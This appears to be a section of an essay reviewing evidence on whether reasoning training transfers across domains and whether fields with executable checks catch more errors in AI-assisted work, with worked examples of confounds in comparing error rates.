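Paper-based fields would benefit from checks they can't run themselves if training on mathematics and code also made models more reliable at legal analysis or engineering judgment, but the evidence from 2025 was discouraging. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 openly available models with their versions from before this kind of training. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 percentage points in the domains the models had trained on and fell by 3.19 points elsewhere. One model's 23-point drop outside its own domain contributed to that average decline.

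Those models had trained on different mixtures of data, so Hu and colleagues also trained three copies of one small model, each on a single kind of problem. Gains carried over between mathematics and code in both directions, but not to legal, financial and medical questions, where reasoning has no fixed sequence of steps. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) tested more than 20 models and found that mathematical gains carried over to other tasks in only some of them.

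Yin and colleagues found that the benefits of training a small model on mathematics with verified answers partly carried over to ordinary conversation. The model's score on AlpacaEval, a test in which an AI judge compares answers to open-ended requests, rose from 4.3 to 29.9. Training on conversations instead, with rewards from a second model that predicts human preferences, raised the score to 61.2. The conversation-trained model also scored 79.2% on a standard mathematics test, close to the mathematics-trained model's 79.8%, but did slightly worse on the hardest competition problems.

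So easy checking was less essential for teaching this model mathematics than the verifier's law implies. The conversation scores don't measure errors, though, because the judge chose the better answer, which could still be wrong. The model also hadn't been trained to answer requests before, so some of its improvement may have come from learning to respond helpfully at all.

Transfer can also fail between tasks that look nearly identical. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) trained a model to work backwards from a small program's output to inputs that could have produced it. The model was about 90% accurate on programs it hadn't seen, and usually reasoned step by step. Accuracy stayed above 80% when the researchers asked for more answers per problem, but fell to 6% when they used programs whose inputs and outputs had different lengths. On those programs, the model mostly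 stopped reasoning and guessed whole strings of digits until it ran out of space.

The model had learned a good method and then failed to use it, so a high score on the original problems did not reveal the failure. Adding single-answer problems to the training restored much of the lost accuracy, even though they looked less like the problems the model was failing. What a model trains on may therefore matter more than how closely the training resembles the final task.

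These experiments mostly used models far smaller than the leading ones, which train on a much wider mix of tasks, so the results can't establish how well the leading models transfer what they learn. Some evidence about larger models is consistent with these results. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did well at the engineering, where they could run their code and see what happened, but poorly at drawing conclusions. It is safest to expect gains to carry over well to similar problems and unevenly to other problems.

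### Do executable fields catch more errors?

Fields whose work a computer can run may catch more errors than fields whose work people have to check by reading. Formal proof supports this, since a proof checker's kernel would have caught the sign error that led OpenAI to withdraw a manuscript in October.

The thesis holds less well elsewhere. GPT-5.5 found 81% of the errors that Zubeldia and colleagues planted in machine-learning papers, while Bhadra's testbenches found 57% of small faults in circuits. This shows that an executable check can be worse than a good reader, though not that reading is better than simulation, because the errors were of different kinds. The training study's faulty script and the beam with the wrong supports are clearer counterexamples, since both pass the executable checks in their fields.

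A check catches an error when the error changes something that the check compares with an independent standard. A proof assistant's kernel checks each proof against its statement, whereas a rerun compares a script's result only with a table made by the same script. A field can therefore catch nearly all errors of one kind and almost none of another.

The LessWrong post *9 kinds of hard-to-verify tasks* lists several different situations that "hard to check" can describe. One response to it separates out tasks that are only expensive to check and predicts that AI systems will take these over much sooner than the rest. Laboratory science partly belongs to this group, since a robot can make and measure a material if somebody pays for it. Money alone won't settle whether a theorem matters or whether a conclusion follows from the evidence.

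Anyone who compares error counts between fields also has to allow for errors that nobody found. *One note in three* (2026) examined 565 medical notes that AI software had written from consultations and verified at least one failure in 31.3% of them. The paper presents this as a minimum, because its screening could discard real errors as well as doubtful ones. If another field reported errors in only 5% of its documents, the documents might contain fewer errors, or the inspections might have missed more. The rechecks of SWE-bench Verified showed that a stronger inspection can find many more errors in the same work.

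Error rates also depend on what researchers count. *Between the Commits* (2026) studied a program written entirely by AI and found that about 6% of the checkable facts in the AI's responses were wrong, but that roughly one response in every four or five contained an error. Someone comparing this project with another could honestly report either figure as its error rate.

Differences in the producer's accuracy also confound the comparison, and training on verified rewards probably makes this worse. Suppose that 75% of outputs are correct in each of two fields, and that neither field's check rejects correct work. If one check misses 25% of wrong outputs and the other misses 70%, about 8% and 19% of the accepted work is wrong. Now suppose instead that training has raised accuracy to 90% in the first field, where checking takes little effort, and that accuracy is only 60% in the second. About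 3% and 32% of the accepted work is then wrong. The gap between the fields has grown from 11 points to 29, although the checks haven't changed. Someone comparing published errors would attribute the whole gap to better checking.

Work that people manage to formalise may also have been easier from the start. Suppose half of 1,000 results are straightforward, with 2% wrong, and half are intricate, with 10% wrong. If people formalise 80% of the straightforward results and 20% of the intricate ones, 3.6% of the formalised group will be wrong before any kernel checks them, compared with 8.4% of the other group. OpenAI's three withdrawn manuscripts had no Lean proofs, which could partly reflect this difference in difficulty as well as Lean's ability to catch errors.

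Avoiding these confounds would require measuring error detection in AI-assisted work across fields with a single method, and we know of no study that does this. Nguyen and colleagues come closest. They used papers from eight fields with planted errors, but they tested only AI reviewers reading text and did not compare them with the test suites, kernels, reruns and independent calculations that the fields also use.

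To compare the fields properly, researchers would need to have the same AI systems produce work in each field, plant similar kinds of error in it (a wrong assumption, an omitted case, a conclusion that doesn't follow) and put it through that field's usual checks. They would also need to record whether people act on what they find. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts caught 44% of the errors planted in an AI system's judgments of teaching videos and objected to 10% of its correct judgments. But they revised their own ratings in only 21% of the cases with planted errors, slightly more often than when the judgments were correct (17%).
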